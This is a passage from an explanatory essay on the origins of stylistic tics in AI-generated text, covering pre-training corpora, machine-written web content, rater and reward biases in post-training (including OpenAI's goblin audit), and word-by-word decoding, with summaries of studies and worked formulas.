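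Smaller differences between corpora leave traces too. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained models from scratch on four web corpora, using the same recipe for each. They measured how closely the vocabulary of a corpus fits that of a standard test with

UCE(Q, P) = −Σ_w Q(w) log₂ P(w)

Here Q(w) is the word w's share of the test, and P(w) is its share of the corpus. If a word makes up 1% of the test, doubling its frequency in the corpus lowers the total by about 0.01 bits. Models trained on corpora with lower totals scored higher.

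Corpora differ in more than vocabulary, so Kim and colleagues also varied the vocabulary within individual corpora by keeping only the documents closest to a set of seven tests. In one corpus, accuracy on those tests rose by about 14 percentage points per bit. Accuracy on four other tests showed no such trend, so the benefit depended on which words the documents contained.

This is good evidence that word frequencies in a corpus affect which words a base model predicts. It is weaker evidence about style, because the tests score answers that someone else wrote rather than text the model generated. The measure also ignores punctuation, so it can't be used to study em dashes. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the effect persists after supervised fine-tuning and preference learning.

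Work on historical models suggests that later training can quickly add modern habits. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary fine-tuning brings modern language back into a historical model even when the examples contain no modern facts. To avoid this, they built their example answers only from words in the historical source passage, plus a short list of function words. Levine and colleagues, by contrast, used a modern model to rate Talkie's answers. After that stage, a smaller version of Talkie was "speaking in listicles", although its pre-training text was almost entirely from before 1931, so a model can evidently learn to favour lists without a pre-training corpus full of markdown.

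Underwood and colleagues found a result that theories about modern training text don't easily explain. They trained a classifier to distinguish real historical prose from machine imitations, and scored each model's writing on a scale where 100 means indistinguishable from the real thing. The base version of Talkie scored only 32.6. Errors in the scanned text and incoherence may partly explain the low score, but if it reflects style at all, some of what marks machine prose doesn't come from the web.

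### Machine-written text in the corpus

A newer version of the view is that models now inherit habits from earlier models, because so much of the web is machine-written. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web and a major source of training text. It estimates that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. Among English-only pages, the share was 32.8%.

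Pew Research Center found a much lower share, with strong signs of machine authorship on about 10% of English pages in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026). Pew reported the share of pages that one detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for their detectors' misses and false alarms, partly by running them on pages from before 2022. The exact share is uncertain, but either figure amounts to a great deal of text.

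The web's style has changed as well. Pew Research Center found that the combined use of 27 words and phrases typical of AI, including "delve" and "tapestry", rose from 11.9 to 26.0 per 10,000 words between early 2023 and early 2026. Commas before the last item in a list rose from 34.0 to 55.5. These counts cover only pages with a publication date, about 10% to 15% of Pew's sample. Em dashes have also spread in more formal writing, including medical preprints (*Em-ergence of the em-dash*, 2026) and congressional press releases (*The em-dash em-beds in Congress*, 2026).

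How much a new base model would inherit depends on who wrote the machine text. If a share q of the words in a corpus comes from machines, a model that copies the corpus perfectly will use a pattern at the rate

r_new = (1 − q) × r_human + q × r_machine

In a simple example, 24% of the words in a new model's training text are machine-written, and the human-written rest has the OpenWebText rate of 1.6 em dashes per 1,000 words. The new model would use about 3.8 dashes per 1,000 words if GPT-4.1 had written all the machine text, and about 1.6 if GPT-5.4 had. Real corpora are messier, since developers filter pages and a page with some machine text may be mostly human. But the result always lies between the human and machine rates, so inheritance could keep a habit going without explaining how it first became excessive.

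That models do inherit habits this way is still mostly conjecture. Goedecke says that today's models certainly pick up some of their em dashes from other models' text, but offers no data. Visokay and colleagues expect future models to write less like people and more like their predecessors, and did not train any models to find out. (Developers also train models on other models' answers deliberately, during fine-tuning, which is a separate route.)

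The em dash has become rarer in the output of OpenAI's models, even as it has become more common on the web. Post-training may have removed a habit that the base model learned from its training text, but nobody outside the company can tell from the finished model. It is also unclear whether machine-generated text makes writing style on the web more uniform. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) quotes an abstract by Dolezal and colleagues, who found evidence that such text makes web pages more similar in meaning, but no statistically significant evidence that it reduces stylistic diversity.

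A proper test would train two base models with the same recipe, one on a recent crawl and the other on the same crawl with the machine-written pages replaced by human-written pages on similar subjects. If the first model used more of the familiar tics, the difference would measure how much it had picked up from the machine-written pages. Kim and colleagues have already compared corpora in a similar way, using models small enough to train dozens of times.

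## The view that rewards in post-training create the style

On this view, most of the habits that people notice in assistants come from post-training, because graders favour certain words and phrases. If the habits came only from pre-training text, a base model would already have them. Graders may favour these words without meaning to. A rater who picks the clearer of two answers also rewards "delve" if that answer happens to contain it.

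The best evidence for this view comes from two academic studies and an internal inquiry at OpenAI. The academics could test human raters but had no access to the rewards used to train commercial models, while OpenAI could check the rewards it had used.

### The puzzle of "delve"

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT “Delve” So Much?*, searched 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024. They discarded words with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", until they had 50 unexplained ones. They also had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from its own summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were significantly more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals. "Delves" had risen the most in PubMed, from 0.21 to 14.38 per million words.

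Juzek and Ward listed the possible causes: the pre-training text, the example answers used in fine-tuning, the architecture, algorithms such as the one that splits text into tokens, the request for scientific prose, and human feedback. They could test only some of these, and only indirectly. The 21 words were far rarer in research abstracts, news and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's abstracts, so copying from that sort of text is an unlikely cause. The words also weren't especially common in any national variety of English they checked, which counts against the theory that the words came from the dialects of OpenAI's raters. But their samples of most varieties had only about a million words each, so "delve" could easily be missing from them.

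They then compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2, a base model and a post-trained chat model. Both processed the human abstracts and ChatGPT's versions, and Juzek and Ward measured how surprising each set was to each model, per word:

| Abstracts | Llama 2 base | Llama 2 chat |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| Written by ChatGPT | 1.633 | 0.886 |

The base model scored the two sets about equally, while the chat model scored ChatGPT's abstracts as clearly less surprising. The two versions of Llama share an architecture, so something in post-training brought the chat model closer to ChatGPT's style. The comparison can't show that the 21 words were responsible, because ChatGPT's abstracts differ from human ones in many other ways. It also can't separate the effects of preference learning from those of supervised fine-tuning, since the chat model had been through both.

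A direct test of raters was inconclusive. Juzek and Ward recruited 201 people in India to choose between two abstracts of the same paper, one with at least three of the 21 words and one with none. Across 607 ratings, participants slightly preferred the versions without the words, but the preference was not statistically significant. Abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence did worst, perhaps because participants already associated the word with ChatGPT. Juzek and Ward also suspected that forcing ChatGPT to include particular words had made those abstracts worse. They left the cause open.

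### A second test with human raters

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, returned to the question with a newer and smaller pair of models, the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.2-3B. Each model continued 9,853 abstracts from 2020 after seeing the first half. These are some of the words that the post-trained version used more often:

| Word | Base, per million words | Post-trained, per million words |
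|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

"Nuanced" rose by more than 8,300%, but its base rate is only one or two occurrences in 2.3 million words, so the exact percentage means little. "Radar" is probably on the list only because a few of the abstracts were about radar. The overall pattern is more convincing. The post-trained model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those significantly more often than the human authors did in the second halves they wrote.

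Juzek and Ward tested whether raters favour such words. For each of 50 abstracts, the post-trained Llama wrote 500 versions from a list of keywords. They kept the versions of about 100 words and threw out any that contained one of the 21 words from their first study, because of the backlash against "delve". They scored the remaining 8,710 versions by adding up each word's percentage increase in frequency between the two Llama models, divided by 1,000. "Nuanced" added about 8.3 points, and a word that had doubled added 0.1. They chose 30 abstracts and paired a high-scoring version of each with a low-scoring one of similar length. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 points and the low-scoring ones 1.7.

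Developers often hire raters in the Global South, so the study recruited 400 participants from countries in that region where English is widely used, 90% of them from Africa. Nearly half failed attention checks, answered implausibly fast or completed too few items. The remaining participants gave 4,039 ratings and chose the high-scoring version 52.4% of the time.

Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant (p < 0.01), but their main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although there were only 30 pairs and each participant rated up to 20 of them. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs, which gave the same estimate of 52.4%, with a z-score of 33.2. That z-score measures the estimate's distance from zero, but a preference requires a rate above 50%. Dividing the estimate by the z-score gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage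 points, which puts 52.4% only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. The result is in the predicted direction but too close to chance to establish a preference.

When the high-scoring version contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase in Llama, participants chose it in only 46.6% of ratings, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" stood out to participants as "delve" had before, though they noticed this pattern only after the experiment. If they are right, raters recruited today may be unable to reproduce the judgements that shaped earlier models, because people have since learned what machine prose looks like.

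### How a slight preference could become a tic

A preference of 52.4% seems too weak to produce an obvious habit, even if it is real. But training can magnify it. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, which relates the rewards of two answers to the chance that a rater prefers the first:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

A 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.096. To find its effect on the trained model, we can substitute this gap for λΔ in the rule given earlier for Clark and colleagues' length penalty. The odds of the favoured version rise about elevenfold at β = 0.04, the value in that example, and by a factor of 2.6 under a stronger restraint of β = 0.1. A bias too small for raters to notice in themselves could therefore become conspicuous in a model, although the calculation is idealised because it assumes that the reward model learns the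 raters' preference exactly and that training reaches its optimum.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a more general bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters may favour the more typical of two equally good answers. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and measure how typical an answer is by its probability under a base model. Leaving out a noise term, they write the reward for answer y to prompt x as

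r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

The first term is how good the answer really is, π_ref is the base model's probability for it, and α is the strength of the bias. Training with this reward gives each answer a new probability proportional to π_ref × exp(r / β). The bias term contributes a factor of π_ref^(α/β), so the result is

π_new(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

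When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so their relative probabilities depend only on π_ref^γ. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. Suppose the four possible continuations of "The garden was" were complete answers of equal quality, and α equalled β. Then γ would be 2, and the probability of "not" would rise from 64% to 87%, as it did at temperature 0.5 in the earlier table. But here the change is part of the model, so it remains when someone samples at temperature 1.

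To check whether α is above zero, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and tested whether raters scored the more probable answer as more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07. This is good evidence that raters favour more probable text, but weaker evidence of a bias, because two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, and the clearer one may both be more probable and deserve a higher rating. One also cannot insert 0.57 directly into the formula to calculate γ, because the estimate is based on log-probabilities per token, while the formula needs the log-probability of the whole answer.

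The theory fits some familiar repetition in machine-written stories. Zhang and colleagues print three that had to begin "Without a goodbye,". In all three, a woman called Elara vanishes and her side of the bed is cold. If the base model already slightly favoured that name and that scene, typicality bias could have made them almost inevitable.

Typicality bias explains "nuanced" less well, because it strengthens what a base model already favours, and Llama's base model hardly used the word. Another difficulty for this explanation is that much of the loss of variety happens before preference learning starts. Zhang and colleagues scored how much poems by Tülu 3 70B differed in meaning. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference learning, so about 70% of the fall came during supervised fine-tuning. But according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes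 Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning on examples can raise or lower a model's diversity, depending on the model and the data.

### What raters choose in practice

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What’s in My Human Feedback?*, looked for raters' preferences without deciding in advance what to look for. They examined seven collections of paired answers in which one of each pair had been the winner. For each pair, they took the difference between numerical summaries of the two texts and trained a sparse autoencoder to break it down into 32 features per collection. A language model described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how much the feature changed an answer's chance of winning when length was held constant. (The autoencoder here analyses the texts in the data, so its features don't describe the inside of any model trained on them.)

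| Collection | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic framing that omits criticism | +12 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| Reddit | A definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |

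Raters consistently favoured structured formatting, which could help explain why assistants write so many lists. Raters on Reddit and LMArena also favoured jokes and informality, but those in some of the other datasets marked them down. Developers often mix such datasets, so a single training set can contain opposite judgements of the same feature. Preferences also vary within a dataset. Raters in Community Alignment strongly favoured bullet points overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs.

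They also distinguish the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that its raters express. If both answers in every pair contain a tic such as "delve", raters have no opportunity to discourage it, and we can't tell from their choices whether they like it.

Movva and colleagues point out that the win rates are correlations, so raters may have been responding to something else. A model can still learn the correlation. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, apparently because the topic was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model trained on these choices might give such answers lower scores even where sustainability is relevant.

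LMArena's voters tended to reject answers that refused a harmful request. Movva and colleagues also reversed the winner in up to 1,000 of the clearest cases and trained a reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no clear loss elsewhere. A fairly small group of choices can have a large effect on what a reward model favours. Nobody has published the equivalent experiment for "delve", and 32 features per collection are generally too coarse to isolate one word.

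### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the most detailed public account of a reward promoting a single tic. It explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked them to check for that word too. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and the use of "gremlin" by 52%, but neither increase seemed alarming at the time.

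Staff and users noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI examined where it occurred. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be playful and avoid taking itself too seriously. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy as without it. A general internet fashion would have spread more evenly across personalities. The instructions to be playful could account for some of the difference between personalities, but if they stayed the same from one model to the next, they could not account for the increase between models.

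To examine the rewards, OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI does not report how large the difference in scores was.

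The audit could not explain why goblins also appeared in conversations without the Nerdy personality, since OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. OpenAI then tracked mentions during training with and without those instructions, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions rose from 10 to 20 per 1,000 answers with the instructions, they might have risen from 0.1 to 0.2 without them. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred to conversations without the instructions. This is plausible because the same parameters are used in both settings, but another cause affecting both could produce the same pattern. OpenAI doesn't report a training run without the Nerdy reward, which would help rule out that possibility.

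The company also describes how the habit could reinforce itself:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the high-scoring answers contain a goblin.
3. The model writes goblins more often during training.
4. OpenAI uses some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model learns from those examples to mention goblins even more.

OpenAI staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. They also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. ChatGPT never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. This increase is consistent with the fine-tuning data having carried the habit forward, but OpenAI did not measure how much of it came from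 those examples.

The loop makes it harder to tell where a tic comes from. After one round, a habit that began with a reward also appears in the example answers, so someone who examined only those answers would reasonably conclude that they caused it. Removing the reward may not remove the habit, because the examples still contain it.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. The drop shows how much the personality contributed to ChatGPT's output, but it doesn't test the training explanation, because retiring a personality doesn't retrain the model. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out examples containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to the model's prompt in Codex. The company does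 not report how often goblins appeared in the output of a model trained after both the reward and the examples were removed, and that figure would not separate the effects of the two changes.

OpenAI did all of this by counting words, comparing outputs and auditing rewards. It did not report examining the model's activations or searching for a direction or feature associated with goblins. The company could try a fix without doing either, as it could with the flattering GPT-4o update.

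### What the rewards leave unexplained

OpenAI found that a reward favoured goblins but didn't explain why. Perhaps a grader looking for playfulness treated a goblin metaphor as a sign of it, but puns or wizards could have shown playfulness equally well. OpenAI doesn't say how the reward worked or whether a person, a model or both produced the scores. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model sometimes writes, so the first goblins must have come from something else, such as the pre-training text or the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI says the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1.

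Juzek and Ward's explanation has a similar gap. A reward can explain how a preference got into a model without explaining why raters had that preference. Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried raters may treat certain words as a sign of quality, or that younger raters may like words that were already becoming more common, but their experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities.

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the goblin audit, because it would require the answers written during training, their reward scores and the usage logs. OpenAI has little obvious reason to invent an embarrassing fault, but it chose which figures to publish and gave percentages without the underlying counts. Outsiders can examine open models instead. For instance, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) report in *Not X, but When* that the winning answers in two public preference collections contain the Mandarin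 form of negative parallelism more often than the losing ones, though they describe this evidence as observational.

Extending the explanation from one tic to another is also risky. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) calls human feedback "probably the decisive" source of negative parallelism, but acknowledges that it is extrapolating from Juzek and Ward's first study. That study was about individual words and did not settle why models overuse them.

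An audit like OpenAI's can look for a habit's origin in the wrong place, as the word "serendipity" shows. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to pick a word, and 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Parikh traced when the word appeared in OLMo 3.1 32B, which has public checkpoints from each stage of training. The base model never chose it in 199 valid answers. After supervised fine-tuning, it was the most common answer, at 14%. Its share then fell to 7% after preference learning and 2% after reinforcement learning. The word occurs in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, some of which show a tool returning it as a random word. Parikh hasn't shown that those examples caused the habit, but it appeared before any reward could have produced it.

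## The view that writing one word at a time favours safe formulas

A third view emphasises how a model writes more than what it learns from its training text and rewards. The model chooses each token before the rest of the sentence exists and can't delete anything, so phrases that suit many possible endings have an advantage. The usual example is negative parallelism ("not X but Y").

### From "This is" to "not just"

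In *The Most Famous AI Writing Tic Is Also the Most Mysterious* (*The Atlantic*), Oremus (2026) reports a theory from several experts that, after "This is", the words "not just" are both likelier and safer than any particular description of the subject. On this theory, the rest of the sentence is then easier to write, because the model can start with the obvious description and reject it to set up a more striking one.

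Some invented probabilities show how this could work. Suppose a model is describing a community garden and has written "This is". It could continue with many good descriptions, such as "a refuge", "a classroom" or "a protest". Suppose 20 such descriptions have a probability of 3% each, for a total of 60%, another 20 continuations have 1% each, and "not" has the remaining 20%. Together, the first 20 descriptions are three times as likely as a negation, but "not" is by far the most likely single continuation because every negation starts with that word.

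Greedy decoding would therefore write "not" every time. The sentence might then continue like this, treating short phrases as single tokens:

| Text so far | Likeliest continuation | Invented probability |
|---|---|---|
| This is | not | 20% |
| This is not | just | 50% |
| This is not just | a garden | 60% |
| This is not just a garden | but | 90% |
| This is not just a garden but | a refuge | 25% |

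"A refuge" is much more likely at the end than at the start, because fewer phrases contrast well with "a garden". But the five probabilities multiply to only 1.35%, less than half the 3% for "This is a refuge". A decoder that looks one step ahead chooses the more likely opening and ends up with the less likely sentence.

Sampling at temperature 1 removes this advantage, since a model that matches its training text then writes "not" only as often as that text does. For the pattern to become more common in model text than in human text, something has to sharpen the probabilities. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, which raises "not" from 20% to 67%. The typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues proposed could also sharpen the model's own probabilities, so the view best explains how an existing habit becomes more common.

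The pattern also has to be fairly common already, or "not" would never be the most likely next word. Morning Brew (2026) suggests that the phrase may be a hallmark of AI writing because it was already a cliché. It cites *Barron's*, which found the phrase in 49 company documents in 2023, 100 in 2024 and 208 in 2025.

In Oremus's account, the model balances an obvious word against a clever one, and negative parallelism can include both. Pre-training alone gives a model no reason to prefer clever words, so that preference would have to come from rewards in later training. Other explanations don't depend on the model writing one word at a time. Raters may like the pattern because it sounds insightful. The newsletter Cybernetic Forests points to training on problems with checkable answers, which reinforces the language a model used to reach correct solutions. Oremus concludes that nobody seems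 to know for certain why models favour the pattern, possibly including the companies that make them.

### Punctuation that fits almost anything

Lamba makes a similar argument about the em dash in *The Optionality Trap*. A model must choose a punctuation mark before it writes what comes next. After "The policy has three components", a list is clearly coming, so a colon is the natural choice. After "The policy has been debated for years", the sentence could go in many directions. A colon would commit the model to an explanation and a semicolon to a parallel thought, while a dash can introduce a clause, a fragment, an aside or a correction. Lamba thinks models overuse the dash because it is so rarely wrong, even where an editor would prefer another mark.

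Goedecke's objection was that other punctuation marks are flexible too. But a comma can't properly join two complete sentences, and a dash can. Lamba also makes a prediction, which is still untested: models should exceed human dash use most where the continuation is most open. Researchers could measure openness by the entropy of the possible continuations,

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

which is 1 bit for two equally likely continuations and about 4.3 bits for 20. They would then compare how often models and people use dashes at points with similar entropy.

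One weakness of the argument is that pre-training doesn't reward a model for leaving its options open. If the author used a comma, predicting a dash counts as an error, no matter how many continuations the dash would suit. Reinforcement learning scores whole answers, so it could make a punctuation mark more common if that mark seldom leads to a clumsy sentence. This theory, like the one about "not just", may therefore depend on reinforcement learning.

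### Repetition in model text

If models favour safe formulas, their text should repeat itself more than human text does. Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, compared a 2022 "memoir" by ChatGPT with an excerpt of similar length from *The Education of Henry Adams*, the American historian's autobiography. ChatGPT used "despite these challenges" 16 times and "as an AI" 110 times. Adams's most frequent three-word sequence, "he could not", appeared 22 times. Massaro also divided the number of different four-word sequences by the total number:

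| Text | Different four-word sequences, as a share of all |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's memoir | 75.6% |
| *The Education of Henry Adams* | 98.9% |
| Mixed model text, 8 million words | 68.8% |
| Mixed human text, 8 million words | 88.7% |

Adams is a high standard for any writer, and "as an AI" looks more like a disclaimer models were trained to give than a safe way to continue a sentence. The larger collections are a better comparison. In them, models wrote "one of the most" 2,787 times and people 870 times. But the model texts came from a limited set of prompts, which could explain some of the repetition.

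Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, measured repetition with gzip, a standard program for shrinking files. It replaces a string that has already occurred with a short reference to the earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more. Their measure is

R(x) = C(x) / |x|

where |x| is the size of the text in bytes and C(x) is its size after compression. They compared people's continuations of a passage with continuations by six models, using texts of about 480 words. The models' text had lower ratios on average. After about 20 sentences its ratio kept falling, while the ratio for human text levelled off.

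The difference did not hold in short posts. Hadad and colleagues compared Reddit with Moltbook, a social network where AI agents write the posts, and found that the agents' posts were slightly less compressible than people's. The gap narrowed after about 25 sentences. The agents' prompts may have encouraged a casual style, and short texts also have little room for repetition.

These results fit the view but don't favour it over the others, because any habit makes text more compressible, whether it comes from old books, raters or the decoder. A comparison within the Llama family is more helpful. Instruction tuning moved the models' text closer to human text on these measures, so at least some of the excess regularity was there before post-training. That supports a cause other than rewards for the general regularity, but not necessarily for any particular tic.

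### Whether a model has to correct itself

Epanorthosis is the classical name for going back over one's words to strengthen, soften or withdraw them. Cicero used it against Catiline: "Yet this man lives. Lives? Nay, he even comes into the Senate." *Artificial Epanorthosis*, a July 2026 paper by Federico Boggia, considers whether models do this because they can't delete a weak word and can only repair the sentence by adding a stronger one, as in "good, indeed excellent".

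Boggia replies that a well-trained model usually produces the intended word the first time, so it should rarely be forced to correct itself. On this account, the habit comes from training, mainly on promotional web text and raters' preferences. Writing without revision only leaves the habit in the text, whereas a human writer might have edited it out.

This is a good answer to the idea that models are repairing mistakes, but a weaker one to the theory Oremus reports, in which "not" is an easy way to start and there is no mistake to repair. Boggia accepts a version of that theory, describing the pattern as a high-probability path that decoding can amplify.

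Human speech is a useful comparison because speakers can't delete their words either. Boggia and a second annotator marked genuine corrections in a sample of Italian texts. They found seven in transcribed speech, and a detector for the "not X but Y" pattern caught one. Five of the six it missed used expressions such as "cioè" ("that is") and "diciamo" ("let's say"). Seven cases are very few, but they suggest that people who can't delete their words tend to correct themselves in ways other than "not X but Y".

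Boggia also counted the pattern in English texts by people and by three Claude models of different sizes. These are the rates per 10,000 words:

| Genre | People | Claude models | Ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
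| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

Only the results for speeches and informal answers are significant at the usual threshold, and neither would remain so after a strict correction for running seven tests. The human speeches are also old, and include some by Lincoln and Jefferson.

The detector's errors also complicate the comparison. When Boggia checked the Italian version, 82% of what it flagged in model text was genuine, compared with 17% in human text, where "not" and "but" often mark an ordinary contrast. If the English version had the same error rates, the ratio for speeches would rise to about 11 and the ratio for informal answers to about 0.8, which would remove most of the models' apparent shortfall in informal answers.

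The models wrote every genre one token at a time, so the procedure alone can't explain why the ratio varies between genres. A defender of the view could reply that a speech leaves more choices open at each step than an encyclopedia article does. Boggia acknowledges that the counts can't establish the cause, because they include no base models and all three Claude models share a training pipeline.

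A further experiment shows that writing one token at a time doesn't make the pattern unavoidable. Boggia fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on plainly worded Italian answers. The model still wrote this way, but the pattern's rate fell from 75.4 to 1.7 per 10,000 words. Training can remove a pattern it didn't create, though, so this result doesn't show where the pattern came from.

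### The same procedure with different results

Differences between models are a more serious difficulty. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, had models write research papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. Each model then rewrote its paper in response to a critical review. The researchers counted two relatives of negative parallelism, "rather than" and "X, not Y". These are the rates per 1,000 words for papers based on work from 2019:

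| Writer | "Rather than", draft | "Rather than", revised | "X, not Y", draft | "X, not Y", revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.11 | – | 0.04 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.62 | 1.98 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.98 | 1.84 | 1.23 | 1.77 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

In its first drafts, GPT-6 Sol used "rather than" about 25 times as often as GPT-4o, although both models write one token at a time. The figures for Claude and Tülu cover 45 papers, and those for the other models cover 200.

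The revisions are also hard to reconcile with the view, because the combined rate of contrasts rose after revision in GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. A model rewriting a paper has the complete draft in its context, so how each sentence will end should be much less uncertain. If that uncertainty produced the contrasts, revision should have reduced them. This test is imperfect, because a reviewer's complaint about exaggerated claims can separately lead a model to write phrases like "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism".

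Peng and colleagues found similar differences with the Mandarin form of negative parallelism. Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as people did. Ten of twelve versions of small open models used it fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, while people used it 0.94 times.

They also classified 307 of the commercial models' uses. Claude assigned the labels, and people reviewed them. In 24.1%, nothing in the context gave a reason to mention the rejected idea, compared with 12.1% of 33 human uses. This is to be expected if Oremus is right, since the model may write the first half of the formula only to make the second half easier. But another 28.0% of the models' uses repeated a point that the answer had already settled. These typically came about 86% of the way through the answer, when the model had few decisions left to put off.

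A defender could reply that writing one word at a time favours formulas in every model, and that the strength of the effect depends on how much post-training sharpens the model's probabilities. That could explain why some models are more formulaic overall, but not why GPT-6 Astra largely avoids em dashes while overusing corrective phrases, when the view treats both as safe choices. Base models also write one token at a time, so if the procedure is enough to produce the habit, a base model sampled at a low temperature should have it too.

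## At what stage of training the style appears

Suppose a base model and its post-trained counterpart continue the same opening paragraph. If models copy the style from their pre-training text, the base model's continuation should contain the familiar tics about as often as that text does. If rewards create the style, the base model should mostly lack those tics. If writing one word at a time is enough to produce the style, both models should have the tics, because both write that way.

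These predictions are tentative. A base model continues the document it is given, so a human-written opening should make its output more like human prose, even if its training text contains a lot of machine writing. The word-by-word view also predicts little excess in a base model sampled at temperature 1, unless something sharpens its probabilities. And because post-training usually begins with example answers, a habit found only in the post-trained model could come from those examples rather than from rewards.

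### One opening, three continuations

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) made the most careful comparison so far in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*. They took 100 openings from each of five kinds of human writing, almost all of it written before ChatGPT. For each opening, they compared the author's continuation with those of a base model and its post-trained counterpart. They used eight such pairs of open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, and kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human one.

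Their first measure was how much of each text also occurs, word for word, in a large collection of text from before 2023. At each word, they found the longest run of words starting there that appears anywhere in the collection. The overlap density of a text t is the average length of these runs,

ρ(t) = (1/N) Σ ℓ_i

where N is the number of words in the text and ℓ_i is the length of the run that starts at word i. Take the five words "The garden was quietly furious". If the longest matching runs have lengths 3, 2, 3, 2 and 1, the overlap density is 11/5, or 2.2. The averages came out in the same order for every kind of writing:

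| Kind of writing | Human | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.22 | 8.82 | 6.25 |
| News articles | 11.74 | 7.78 | 5.34 |
| College essays | 10.73 | 5.70 | 4.87 |
| Creative fiction | 10.27 | 6.76 | 5.16 |
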